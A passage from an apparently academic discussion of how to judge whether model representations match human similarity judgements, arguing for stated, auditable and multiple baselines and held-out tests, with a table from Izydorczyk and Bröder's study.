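Models can also agree with each other without agreeing with people. Even the dimensions that recur across many vision models match human odd-one-out choices only modestly better than guessing. Language models may do better. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space of perceived similarities* reports that people's judgements about images and about language have similar structures, and that models based on large language models fitted these judgements best. Such models are therefore useful sources of candidate baselines, but even the best-fitting model can leave much of the structure in people's judgements unexplained.

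Agreement among models would not guarantee that their representations are accurate either, because models trained on similar data can share errors. Even without errors, they could agree on only one of several structures in the world. For example, models might all represent the morphing shapes as a ring because neighbouring images look alike, but a developer who needs six classes would still have good reason to use a different baseline.

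### Conclusions that depend on a stated baseline

Goodman compared similarity with motion, which physicists describe relative to a frame of reference. He thought similarity was harder to pin down, but within one test a curated baseline can serve much like a frame of reference. The conclusion then has the form "if the three artists should form separate groups, this model comes closer than that one". Anyone with the embeddings, the baseline and the rules for measuring and rescaling distances can check this.

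This is the best argument for Ashoff and Rodu's requirement that a baseline come from an open process that others can audit. A record of who chose the baseline, when, and for what purpose lets others judge whether it suits the task and whether anyone changed it after seeing the scores. An open process can still produce a poor baseline. For some purposes, an authority decides which baseline applies. For example, a system that applied the 1893 ruling would have to class tomatoes as vegetables, even though botanists class them as fruit.

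Using several baselines shows how much a conclusion depends on the choice of baseline. A developer could ask ten people to each give a baseline separately, then rank the models against each one. If the same model always comes first, the developer can recommend it without deciding whose baseline is best. If the ranking changes, as it does for the morphing shapes, the developer has to state which structure the recommendation assumes. Keeping the baselines separate also avoids averaging them into a structure that none of the ten people hold.

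Deliberately wrong baselines test whether a match is specific. For the paintings, a shape-only test could include drawings with two and four clumps. If the model's space is as close to four clumps as to three, the match with three is weak evidence that the model separates the artists. An item-matched test could group the paintings by their main colour. A model that matched this grouping better than the one by artist might be relying on colour more than style.

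A baseline is also more credible if it helps to explain judgements that had no part in making it. Izydorczyk and Bröder tested this by training new participants on 12 items per domain and asking them to estimate a value for the other 68. The participants estimated the carbohydrate content of foods, life expectancy in countries and the age at which female mammals mature. The researchers then used the dimensions from the earlier similarity ratings to account for these estimates and for the true values:

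| Variance explained | Food | Countries | Mammals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimates | 87% | 88% | 76% |
| One person's estimates, on average | 46% | 38% | 56% |
| True values | 73% | 73% | 66% |

The similarity ratings therefore captured information that people also used in a different task, although they described people's average estimates better than any individual's. The 68 items were new to the participants, but the statistical analysis fitted the weight of each dimension to the same estimates it then explained. A stricter test would fit the weights on half of the items and predict the estimates for the other half. Researchers could also compare baselines this way, by how well each one predicts people's judgements about the held-out items.
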